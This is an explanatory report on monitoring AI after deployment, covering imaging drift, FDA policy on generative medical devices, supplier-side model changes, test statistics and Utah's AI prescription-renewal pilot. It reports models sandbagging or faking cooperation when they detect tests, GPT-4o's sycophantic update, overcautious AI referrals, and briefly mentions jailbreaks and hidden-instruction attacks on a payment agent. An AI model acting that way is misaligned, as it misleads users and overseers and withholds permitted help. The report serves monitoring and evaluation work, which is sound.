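If similarity averages 0.60 within each group and 0.55 between them, the result is 0.60 + 0.60 − (2 × 0.55) = 0.10. If the groups were the same, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. To see whether 0.10 is unusual, the software shuffles the images between the two groups a thousand times and counts how often a random split gives a result at least that large.

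Kore and colleagues found that performance was a poor guide to drift. The diagnostic model's measured performance stayed fairly steady through the start of the pandemic, although the X-rays had clearly changed. A plausible reason is that COVID-19 pneumonia shows up as cloudy patches in the lungs, which the model could already label correctly even though it had no category for the new disease. Monitoring accuracy alone would have missed the change, at a time when doctors needed to know that these patches often had a new cause.

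They also found that detection depended heavily on the number of images and on the patients' characteristics. As a rough illustration of the effect of numbers, suppose a model's score for cloudy patches averages 0.20 on old images, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 0.60 on COVID-19 images. If one new patient in ten has COVID-19, the average for new images rises only to 0.24. With 100 old and 100 new images, that rise is about one standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 of each, it is more than three standard errors. A small hospital might need months to collect enough images.

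Drift alarms also go off for changes that do no harm. A change of file format severely degraded the kidney ultrasound model in Toronto, but the arrival of COVID-19 barely affected measured performance on X-rays. An input monitor can't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, so a person has to check some images and their diagnoses after each alarm.

### Monitoring by hospitals and registries

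Later work has moved towards checking the outputs, often of products whose inner workings the hospital can't see. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated real-time assessment of intracranial hemorrhage detection AI using an ensembled monitoring model*, trained several extra models to do the same job as a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain. When the extra models agree with the product, the radiologist can have more confidence in its answer, and disagreement is a reason to look more closely. They tested the method on 2,919 scans. It can't catch an error that all the models make, because they will still agree.

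The American College of Radiology's Assess-AI registry uses a cheaper reference standard, the radiologist's report on the same scan. Participating practices submit the AI's result with information from that report, and can compare their figures with those of other sites. If the software agrees with radiologists on 94% of scans at most hospitals but 85% at one, the cause is probably local, such as a scanner setting or an unusual mix of patients. High agreement doesn't prove that the software is accurate, though, because the software and the radiologist can both miss the same finding, and a radiologist who has already seen the AI's flag may be inclined to agree with it.

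Results are harder to compare when the AI writes the report. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an FDA research contract to develop a panel of language models that grades AI-written radiology reports. The work will use a million exams, far more than radiologists could reread. The panel's errors will still need to be measured against human graders, as with the bank's chatbot.

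ARPA-H, a federal health research agency, runs a programme called PRECISE-AI to develop tools that automatically monitor and maintain clinical AI. The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes the agency's own research on detecting changes in inputs, monitoring outputs and finding the causes of any decline in performance.

### Who should have to monitor

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including how to detect and respond to changes over time (Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025)). The request proposed no rule, but MedTech Dive reported that AdvaMed, the manufacturers' trade group, still warned the agency that duplicate or prescriptive requirements could harm both safety and innovation, and said existing quality regulations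 already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance.

AdvaMed's objection to uniform rules is reasonable, because a device that measures bone age and one that looks for strokes shouldn't have the same monitoring budget. Its claim that the existing regulations are enough is weaker, because they mostly respond to complaints and design changes, and drift may produce neither. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025), from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, argued that testing before sale is still necessary but not sufficient for AI, because unpredictable behaviour may take time to appear.

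In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association agreed that existing frameworks don't yet fully account for drift, bias and invented content. It also asked the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and to address the infrastructure and resources that monitoring requires, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Hospitals hold the diagnoses, so their staff have to do part of the monitoring, whoever is legally responsible for it.

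### The 2026 paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither final nor draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency already has the legal power to do what the paper describes. It starts from the premise that a maker can't test everything users might ask a generative device.

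The FDA suggests placing each function on two axes. One is how independently it acts, from giving information, through directing someone to do something, to acting under a clinician's supervision and finally acting alone. The other is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, reproduces the agency's examples:

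| Function | Independence | Consequences of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Low | Limited |
| Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care | Low to middle | Severe |
| Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection, without supervision | High | Lower than for the stroke drug |
| Starts orders for a clot-dissolving stroke drug, without supervision | High | Severe |

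Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't move an answer down the first axis if it still directs the patient. The FDA would also judge whole conversations, since a chat can begin with general facts and end with an instruction. Sending every patient to the emergency department would count as a failure too.

A device's position on the grid would determine how much evidence it needs. The maker would first benchmark the finished product, not just the language model inside it, and then confirm the results in more realistic settings, ranging from past cases and shadow mode to a prospective study. Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say how much testing each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to its three existing classes of medical device. Makers could therefore disagree about what they have to do even when they agree on a product's position.

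### Trading evidence before launch for monitoring after it

The most disputed idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a generative device goes on sale in exchange for stronger monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the options under discussion: repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift.

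Innolitics has campaigned since 2024 to trade studies before launch for monitoring afterwards, a change that would benefit its clients. It argues that a study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, months before anyone uses the product, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company, while monitoring covers the version in use and the patients it is used on. The firm is right about the limits of testing at a single point in time, as the sepsis alarm and the Toronto ultrasounds both showed.

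How well monitoring can make up for a small study before launch depends on how quickly it would find a dangerous fault. Suppose a patient-facing chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 2,000. A study of 1,000 conversations before launch would have a 61% chance of seeing no such case, so critics are right that small studies can miss dangerous faults. Monitoring could also be slow to find the fault. If the chatbot held 100,000 conversations a month and clinicians reviewed 500 of them at random, they would need a year to review the roughly 6,000 conversations required for a 95% chance of finding even one dangerous answer, and patients would have received about 600 such answers by then.

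Testing 6,000 conversations before launch would offer the same chance without exposing anybody, provided the test conversations resemble real ones. Testers can't foresee everything patients will type, which is the best argument for some monitoring, but it doesn't justify less testing beforehand when errors are severe. Reviewers can improve the odds by choosing conversations that mention symptoms or events such as chest pain or an overdose, though they will then learn less about the overall error rate.

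Lenz cautions that the monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. The FDA has said before that later data could fill gaps left at approval, but Lenz has found it reluctant to approve devices on that basis. If the FDA approves a device on a promise of monitoring and the maker then monitors it poorly, the agency needs a quick way to restrict sales. Otherwise, patients bear the risk of the early launch and the promised evidence may never be collected.

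The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but wants them refined, and warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). ATA Action, a telehealth group, wants makers held accountable, more use of change control plans, and joint federal and state "sandboxes" (Pennic, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*, 2026). Sandboxes let a company try out a product under relaxed rules, as Utah has done with AI prescription renewals.

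Reports differ on whether any medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. MedTech Dive reported that none does, while Innolitics points to one made by UpDoc and cleared in December 2025. They may be describing the same facts, since Innolitics says that UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the clinical decisions.

*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that, as of October, the FDA planned to finalise its guidance on AI devices and to draft advice on generative AI over the coming year. Covington thinks formal policy on generative AI could take months or years, because the agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

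### The ECRI contract

The FDA has also begun to fund monitoring. On 3 December 2026 ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI devices. Two weeks earlier its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had said in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help it build a framework for measuring how devices perform over time where clinicians use them. He didn't name any hospitals or give a value or timetable for the work.

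Yesil (2026), a doctor, adds in the blog post *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish dashboards. The last hospitals to join would therefore not have a full year of data before 2028.

ECRI also runs its own problem-reporting network, which it extended to AI in 2026. It asks clinicians to report any error that an AI tool may have contributed to, investigates the reports and shares its findings with the people who sent them. This may catch problems that never reach the FDA's database, but reporting is voluntary and the reports don't show how often the tool worked properly.

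A panel of hospitals could supply that missing denominator. One hospital with 200 collapsed lungs a year can measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about 4 percentage points. Thirty such hospitals would have 6,000 cases and a margin of less than 1 point, so a fall of 3 points across the country would be clear within a year. A local failure would be much harder to see in the national average. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50% at one of the thirty, the average would drop by only 1.3 points. ECRI would need to look at each hospital separately and accept noisy figures from the small ones.

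Schabacker wants hospitals to decide, before they buy a device, who will have the authority to take it out of use if its figures are bad. Schabacker also doubts that requiring a clinician to look at each image offers much protection, because the hospital can't learn from a brief glance how often reviewers catch serious errors. The hospital can measure that only by testing the reviewers too, as the bank did when it put deliberately wrong payments in its staff's queue.

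## Language models that their suppliers change

The supplier of a language model decides when to change it and how much to tell customers. A bank that uses the model to answer questions about fees, or a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' notes, may find that its output differs from last month's. By contrast, the maker of a cleared X-ray product has to test an update before hospitals receive it.

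### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known evidence of such a change concerns models that are now long out of date. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on eight tasks. In one, they asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime and told the model to think step by step. Half of the numbers were prime, so guessing would get about 50% right. The March version got 84.0% right and the June version 51.1%. The June version no longer showed its working, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The older GPT-3.5 improved over the same period, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

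The first version of the paper had reported a much larger fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6% to 2.4%, on a test of 500 numbers that were all prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* passed this result on to a wide audience. A reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, added 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) and found that the March version called almost every number prime, while the June version called almost every number composite. On a test containing only primes, this change in the model's usual guess looks like a large loss of ability.

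The reply distinguishes a model's capability from its behaviour, meaning what the model does when given a particular prompt. Capability comes mostly from a long and expensive first round of training. Suppliers then regularly adjust behaviour with cheaper rounds called fine-tuning. On this view, the paper showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but offered no evidence that its capability had.

The revised paper partly answers the objection by using equal numbers of primes and composites. A model that always guessed "prime" would score 50%, and the March version scored 84%. But the reply used harder composites, leaving out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, of which about 95% have such a factor and more than half are even. The March version was probably good at spotting easy composites but, on hard ones, little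 better than a model that always guessed "prime".

A customer's software can fail when it relies on a particular behaviour of a model and that behaviour changes. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. Once the researchers removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, compared with 52% in March. The June version would therefore have disrupted a bank that ran the code directly, but improved results for one that removed the marks first.

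Both problems affect test design. A question set needs examples of every possible answer, with a separate score for each. If every patient in a hospital's test has a drug allergy, the test can't show whether the model wrongly reports allergies for patients who have none. Answer format also needs its own score, so that staff can tell a wrong answer from a correct one that their software can't read.

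### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. The updated model praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat (2025), supported delusions and destructive plans.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version did well on standard question sets before release, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some experienced testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trusted the positive results and released the update.

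The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also begun to use as an extra signal in training. A model trained on such ratings will tend to score well on them, even if it does so by being too agreeable. OpenAI believes that the new signal probably did make the model more agreeable.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release, OpenAI had recognised the problem from early usage and user feedback. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. It also promised to announce small updates, because it had not announced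 this one in advance.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification for its models had a section against sycophancy. OpenAI nevertheless had no release test for sycophancy.

A bank's factual questions could miss this fault too, unless some of them suggest the answer the user expects. A tester might ask whether a borrower's income meets the lending policy, then ask again as a loan officer who is sure that it does. If the model changes its answer, it is agreeing with the officer instead of applying the policy.

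### Faults that reached only some users

OpenAI's update affected everyone at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the programming assistant Claude Code, has described two groups of faults that were harder to find because each affected only some users. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers August and September 2025, and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers March and April 2026.

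| Fault | Effect | Start | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August 2025 | 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September |
| Faulty word selection | The software sometimes discarded the most probable next word | Late August 2025 | 4–12 September |
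| Lower default effort | Claude Code reasoned for less time | 4 March 2026 | 7 April |
| Lost reasoning | After an hour's pause, the assistant became forgetful and repetitive | 26 March 2026 | 10 April |
| Limit on length | Shorter messages, but worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April |

In 2025 the misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. Complaints began in early August, but they looked like the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased the misrouting, which two days later affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same wrong server, so some users had a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Customers who used the model through Amazon or Google were much less exposed, and at the peak 0.18% of requests through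 Amazon were misrouted.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and it normally releases changes to a small group first. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had identified the causes by 12 September and closed the incident on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. Anthropic developed more sensitive tests and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service.

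Anthropic's tests fell short again in 2026. They had shown that the lower effort setting made the model slightly less intelligent but greatly shortened waits, which Anthropic thought worthwhile until users objected. The limit on length passed several weeks of internal testing, and only broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop. The lost-reasoning fault got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test because it appeared only after a long pause, and because two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the same version as the public. It also promised to run broad tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to gradually release changes that might make the model less intelligent.

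The three faults in 2026 were in the products built around the model, so they would not have affected a bank that connected its own software directly to Claude. In August 2025, however, that bank could have received worse answers even though the model version had not changed.

### Fixing the version and keeping a private test

A customer's first protection is to stay on a fixed version of the model. Suppliers can offer dated copies, called snapshots, which let the customer test a new version before switching to it. In 2023 OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, so a customer should find out how long a version will remain available and how much notice the supplier gives. Rules on outside suppliers may already require banks to do this. Fixing the version protects against planned updates, but the customer also has to keep testing, because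 the 2025 faults show that the service can still deteriorate.

The customer needs a private set of test questions with known answers, taken from its own work and covering each use of the model. If the questions are public, they may end up in a model's training data, and a good score would then show only that the model had seen the answers. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked whether organisations had established baselines at all, and wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. The customer can set a baseline by running the questions at launch and keeping every answer. At the same time, it should decide how large a fall in the score would make it act.

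The set should include requests that the model ought to refuse, and similar ones that it ought to answer. Between March and June 2023, the share of 100 sensitive questions that GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. When Chen and colleagues added a jailbreak, a text meant to get around a model's limits, it fell from 78% to 31%. But GPT-4 also answered fewer opinion-survey questions, down from 97.6% to 22.1%. A hospital would want to know if a safer version had also stopped answering nurses' legitimate questions about overdoses.

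### Whether a fall from 92% to 89% is real

Suppose a bank asks its model 500 questions. In May it gets 460 right (92%) and in June 445 (89%). If the bank had used different questions each month, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 500 + 0.89 × 0.11 / 500) = 0.0185

or about 1.85 percentage points. The 95% range for the true change would run from a fall of 6.6 points to a rise of 0.6. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the bank couldn't be confident that anything had changed.

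But if it asked the same 500 questions both times, it can compare the answers in pairs, as with the X-rays that both versions of the collapsed-lung software read. Suppose 20 answers went from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the model were no worse, each of the 25 changes would have been equally likely to go either way. A split of 20 to 5, or a more uneven one, would then happen only about one time in 250, so the fall is almost certainly real. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

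Pairing helps because most questions are easy for both versions or hard for both. If the May and June results were unrelated, about 86 of the 500 pairs would include one right and one wrong answer, and a net loss of 15 would be much less surprising among 86 than among 25. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall from 92% to 89%, the bank would need about 1,500 new questions each month, or about 430 repeated questions if 5% of the answers switch between right and wrong.

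The advantage shrinks if more answers switch. On a US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If the same share of the bank's 500 answers switched, 38 from right to wrong and 23 from wrong to right, accuracy would again fall by 3 points. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time, so the bank would need more questions to be sure that accuracy had fallen.

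Some answers change even without an update, because language models generate text partly at random. Chen and colleagues gave the same opinion survey twice to each of two versions of GPT-3.5. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed, far more than randomness could explain.

If the bank's model were that variable, between 14 and 35 of the 500 answers would switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. Most of the switches would cancel out, so the score would typically move by 4 to 6 questions, or about 1 percentage point. The bank can measure how much its own model varies by running the full test several times at launch. If it then asks each question five times in every test and averages the results, it cuts this noise by more than half. It can also spot a question that the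 model used to get right every time and now gets right three times in five.

If a bank asks each of 500 questions five times, the coin-toss calculation should still count each question once, for example by its majority answer, because repeated answers about overdrafts don't measure accuracy on mortgages. A bank that tests every week also needs a strict threshold. If it raises an alarm whenever chance would produce the result less than 5% of the time, it can expect two or three false alarms a year. With a threshold of 1%, it can expect one about every two years.

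Even a well-designed test would probably have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's misrouting. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, about 4 of the 500 questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Anthropic gave no error rate for misrouted answers, but if they were wrong 28% of the time instead of 8%, the bank's score would have dropped by less than one question. A test run during the worst hour would have shown a drop of about 16 questions. Spreading the questions over the day and week makes short faults easier to catch, though staff and customers may still report them first.

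When a test shows a fall in accuracy, someone should read the answers that changed. Reading 25 answers takes less than an hour and may show that all the new errors concern one product whose fees the model now confuses. The bank can then stop using the model for that product while it investigates.

### Using a second model to grade the answers

Ordinary software can check a fee or a yes-or-no answer, but it can't judge a summary of a patient's notes. People could grade 500 summaries once, but if every test generates each summary five times, they would have 2,500 to grade per test. A second language model can do most of this grading, which is called LLM-as-a-judge. The hospital gives the second model the notes, the summary and a checklist of facts the summary must include and errors it must not contain.

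The grader's own mistakes distort the measured error rate, as in the example of the bank's chatbot, but they do less damage to a comparison over time. Suppose the grader catches 90% of bad answers and wrongly marks 5% of good ones as bad. If the true share of good answers falls by 3 points, the measured share falls by

(0.90 − 0.05) × 3 = 2.55 points

because most of the error affects both months equally. This works only if the grader treats both versions alike. A new version that writes longer summaries might get better marks for length alone. People should therefore grade a sample from each version without knowing which version wrote which summary.

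Overall agreement with human graders can mislead in the same way as overall accuracy did in the payment-screening example, so the hospital has to measure separately how well the grader recognises good summaries and bad ones. If 8% of summaries are bad, a random sample of 200 would contain only about 16 bad ones. If the grader caught 14 of those, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. The hospital can narrow that range by saving bad summaries from earlier tests and writing more.

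The grader may also be a rented model, so the hospital should keep it on a fixed version too. When the hospital has to replace the grader, it can have the new one regrade the stored answers from launch. Otherwise, a stricter grader could make an unchanged model look worse. Rao and colleagues list the balance between automated and human checks among the questions the NIST workshops left open.

### Models that suspect a test

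A scheduled test is useful only if the model responds to test questions as it does to real ones. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, the most advanced models can already tell tests from real use with high reliability. On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, based on tests before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

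Some models also change their behaviour when they recognise a likely test. O'Brien describes models that underperform on tests of dangerous abilities or appear more cooperative than they are. Evaluators look for signs of such recognition mainly by reading a model's written reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to get better at hiding these signs, so written reasoning that doesn't mention a test is weak evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

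A model has no obvious reason to answer a question about overdraft fees differently in a test. The risk that it will behave differently is greater when a bank tests its conduct. The bank with the payment agent used dummy accounts to test the agent on 3,000 invoices containing hidden instructions. If none of the attacks succeeded because the agent recognised that it was being tested, the bank could not conclude that fewer than one in a thousand would succeed on real accounts.

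A customer can make its tests harder to recognise by basing them on real past requests, with the personal details replaced, and sending them through the same software as live work. To check whether the model makes more errors in live use than in tests, staff could review 500 live answers, then resend the same requests in a scheduled test. If 20 answers were wrong only in live use and 5 only in the test, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have recognised the test, or the live conversations may have contained earlier messages that the test left out. To tell which, staff can resend the requests with those messages included.

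## Clinical language models in live use: Utah and Kenya

Stored test questions can show that a language model has changed, but not how well it handles patients who forget an illness or misreport their medicines. Two health projects have tested language models with real patients. In Utah, an AI system decides whether to renew prescriptions, and in Kenya, a tool checks clinicians' decisions during patient visits.

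### What Utah allowed

State and federal laws normally limit prescribing to licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run the state's sandbox for AI products. The office signed an agreement with the company Doctronic in October 2025, and the service opened in January 2026.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite its title. It covers prescription renewals for 30, 60 or 90 days. The AI may not start or change a treatment. The contract lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need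 routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion looks incomplete, because the same memo proposes a compulsory blood test for patients on chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the old label or pill bottle, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses. The system compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national record of dispensed drugs, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. A language model also grades every conversation.

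Doctors check fewer cases as the pilot goes on:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, after the renewal |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus escalated cases each quarter and the whole system each year |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes Phase 2 as a check of 10% of cases. If the state enforces that version, Phase 2 would involve about 100 reviews rather than 1,000.

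Each month Doctronic must report how many renewals the AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed with each kind of decision, and what users complained about. It also sends a random selection of redacted excerpts. It must report harm from a renewal only if it learns of the harm. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the patient's own doctor is not alerted when a renewal happens, though that doctor may be the person most likely to notice a bad one.

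Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet an obligation, the office can demand a plan, and an inadequate plan ends the agreement. But the contract sets no pass mark for any of its measures, and no number of wrong renewals automatically suspends the service. The office can therefore react to a single serious mistake, but it would have to decide afterwards whether the mistake was bad enough to justify action.

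### What 250 clean cases would prove

If a share p of the AI's decisions are wrong, the chance of seeing no error in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is where the rule of thumb in the bank's payment-agent test comes from. It puts these upper limits on the error rate, with 95% confidence:

| Cases reviewed without an error | Error rate could still be as high as |
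|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (Phases 1 and 2 together) | 0.24% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if Phase 1 found no errors, the true error rate could therefore still be one wrong decision in 83. Two errors among the 250 would raise the limit to 2.5%.

The limit for renewals alone is looser, because many of the AI's decisions are referrals to a doctor, which are unlikely to hurt anyone. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. At that rate, 250 decisions include only 180 renewals, which raises the limit on wrong renewals to 1.7%. Those 180 are also spread over 192 drugs, fewer than one each on average, so Phase 1 could easily finish without any renewal of a rarely used but dangerous drug. Requiring 250 reviews in each of the contract's nine drug classes would take 2,250 cases and still provide little evidence about individual drugs.

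The contract also provides for regular updates and for training the AI on clinical outcomes. Under the contract, the count of reviewed patients doesn't restart after a change, so the 1,250 patients could be spread over several versions.

### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. Per 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports work out as follows:

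| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second sided with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, and at least one of two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure makes the AI look better because the second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had disputed, and would probably have questioned some of the 655 renewals the first had approved. If both doctors were equally strict and each approved 91%, they would have approved the same renewal in only 85% of cases (0.91 + 0.91 − 0.97). They would have agreed with each other in about 88% of cases, including the 3% that neither approved. This fits the claim in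 the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the medical board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other.

The 22 doubtful renewals may include few dangerous ones, because a doctor who wants more information hasn't necessarily found an error. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, records no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated the risk in each disagreement as none, minor, or minor to moderate. An outside firm that deliberately attacked the system found possible weaknesses, but the office considered them unlikely to harm ordinary users.

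The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Even an independent doctor who reads only the AI's conversation with a patient can't know about kidney disease the patient forgot to mention.

The state welcomed the AI's overcaution. In its data sheet, quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*, the state saw a long-term benefit in reducing the overcaution but wrote that "we aren't rushing to see that happen". Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the AI approved all 87 overcautious referrals, they would make up about one in nine of its renewals. Doctors judged that those patients could have their drugs, but nobody would have tested how well the retuned AI distinguishes them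 from the 193 it was right to refer. The AI should therefore return to full review after such a change.

### When a random sample is too small

Suppose the service reaches Phase 3 and issues 1,000 renewals a week, of which doctors review 100 at random. If 0.5% are wrong, the chance of finding at least one error in a week is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ = 39%

In most weeks, the doctors would find no errors in their sample, even though about five patients received a wrong renewal. Over four weeks, the chance of finding at least one error rises to 87%, so they would soon learn that errors occur.

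It takes longer to notice that errors have become more common. Suppose the error rate doubles to 1%, and the state acts if it finds ten or more errors in ten weeks of samples. This rule has about a 3% chance of a false alarm at the old rate, and only slightly more than a 50% chance of catching the increase. By the end of those ten weeks, about 100 patients would have had a wrong renewal.

Doctors are more likely to find errors if they select some cases for review by risk. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 weekly renewals are for blood thinners and other riskier drugs, and 4% of these are wrong, compared with 0.3% of the rest. If doctors review all 50 and a random 50 of the others, instead of 100 chosen at random from all renewals, the chance of finding at least one error in a week rises from 39% to 89%.

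Targeted review is worth adding when errors are too rare for a random sample to catch, or when some would do far more harm than others. Reviewers would pick cases that show signs of likely error or harm, such as a risky drug, a complaint, or a dose on the label that doesn't match the pharmacy record. The state would still need the random half, because the system could also fail where nobody expects it, for example by misreading the labels of a harmless drug. To estimate the overall error rate, the state would have to weight the two groups by their size, as the bank did with its payments.

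Utah has moved towards setting different rules for different drugs. In May 2026 the office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list of drugs the AI can renew. The AI would have to ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, and pass the case to a doctor if any answer was yes. Patients on these drugs would also have to see a doctor at about 90 days and then twice a year. According to later slides for the medical board, one drug had been removed from the list.

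The memo also dealt with missing medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but not laboratory results or the doctor's reasons for stopping a drug. The office decided not to require access to full records, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic ask for access or offer a free telehealth visit, and note why patients refuse. Where patients grant access, reviewers could use their records to check how often the AI's conversation missed something important, although patients who refuse may differ from those who agree.

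### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. They argued that every refill needs a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

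The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They offered to share the agreement rates with the board, and the two sides later set up a working group. Their reply answered the worry about immediate danger, but the board's objection applies mainly to the later phases. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, and that none of the five people then overseeing the programme was a doctor. The state's slides list a broader advisory group that includes clinicians.

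National groups made similar objections. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without appropriate oversight by doctors put patients at risk. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, rejected the idea that renewal is a low-risk administrative task. The American College of Physicians wants AI to complement doctors' judgement rather than replace it.

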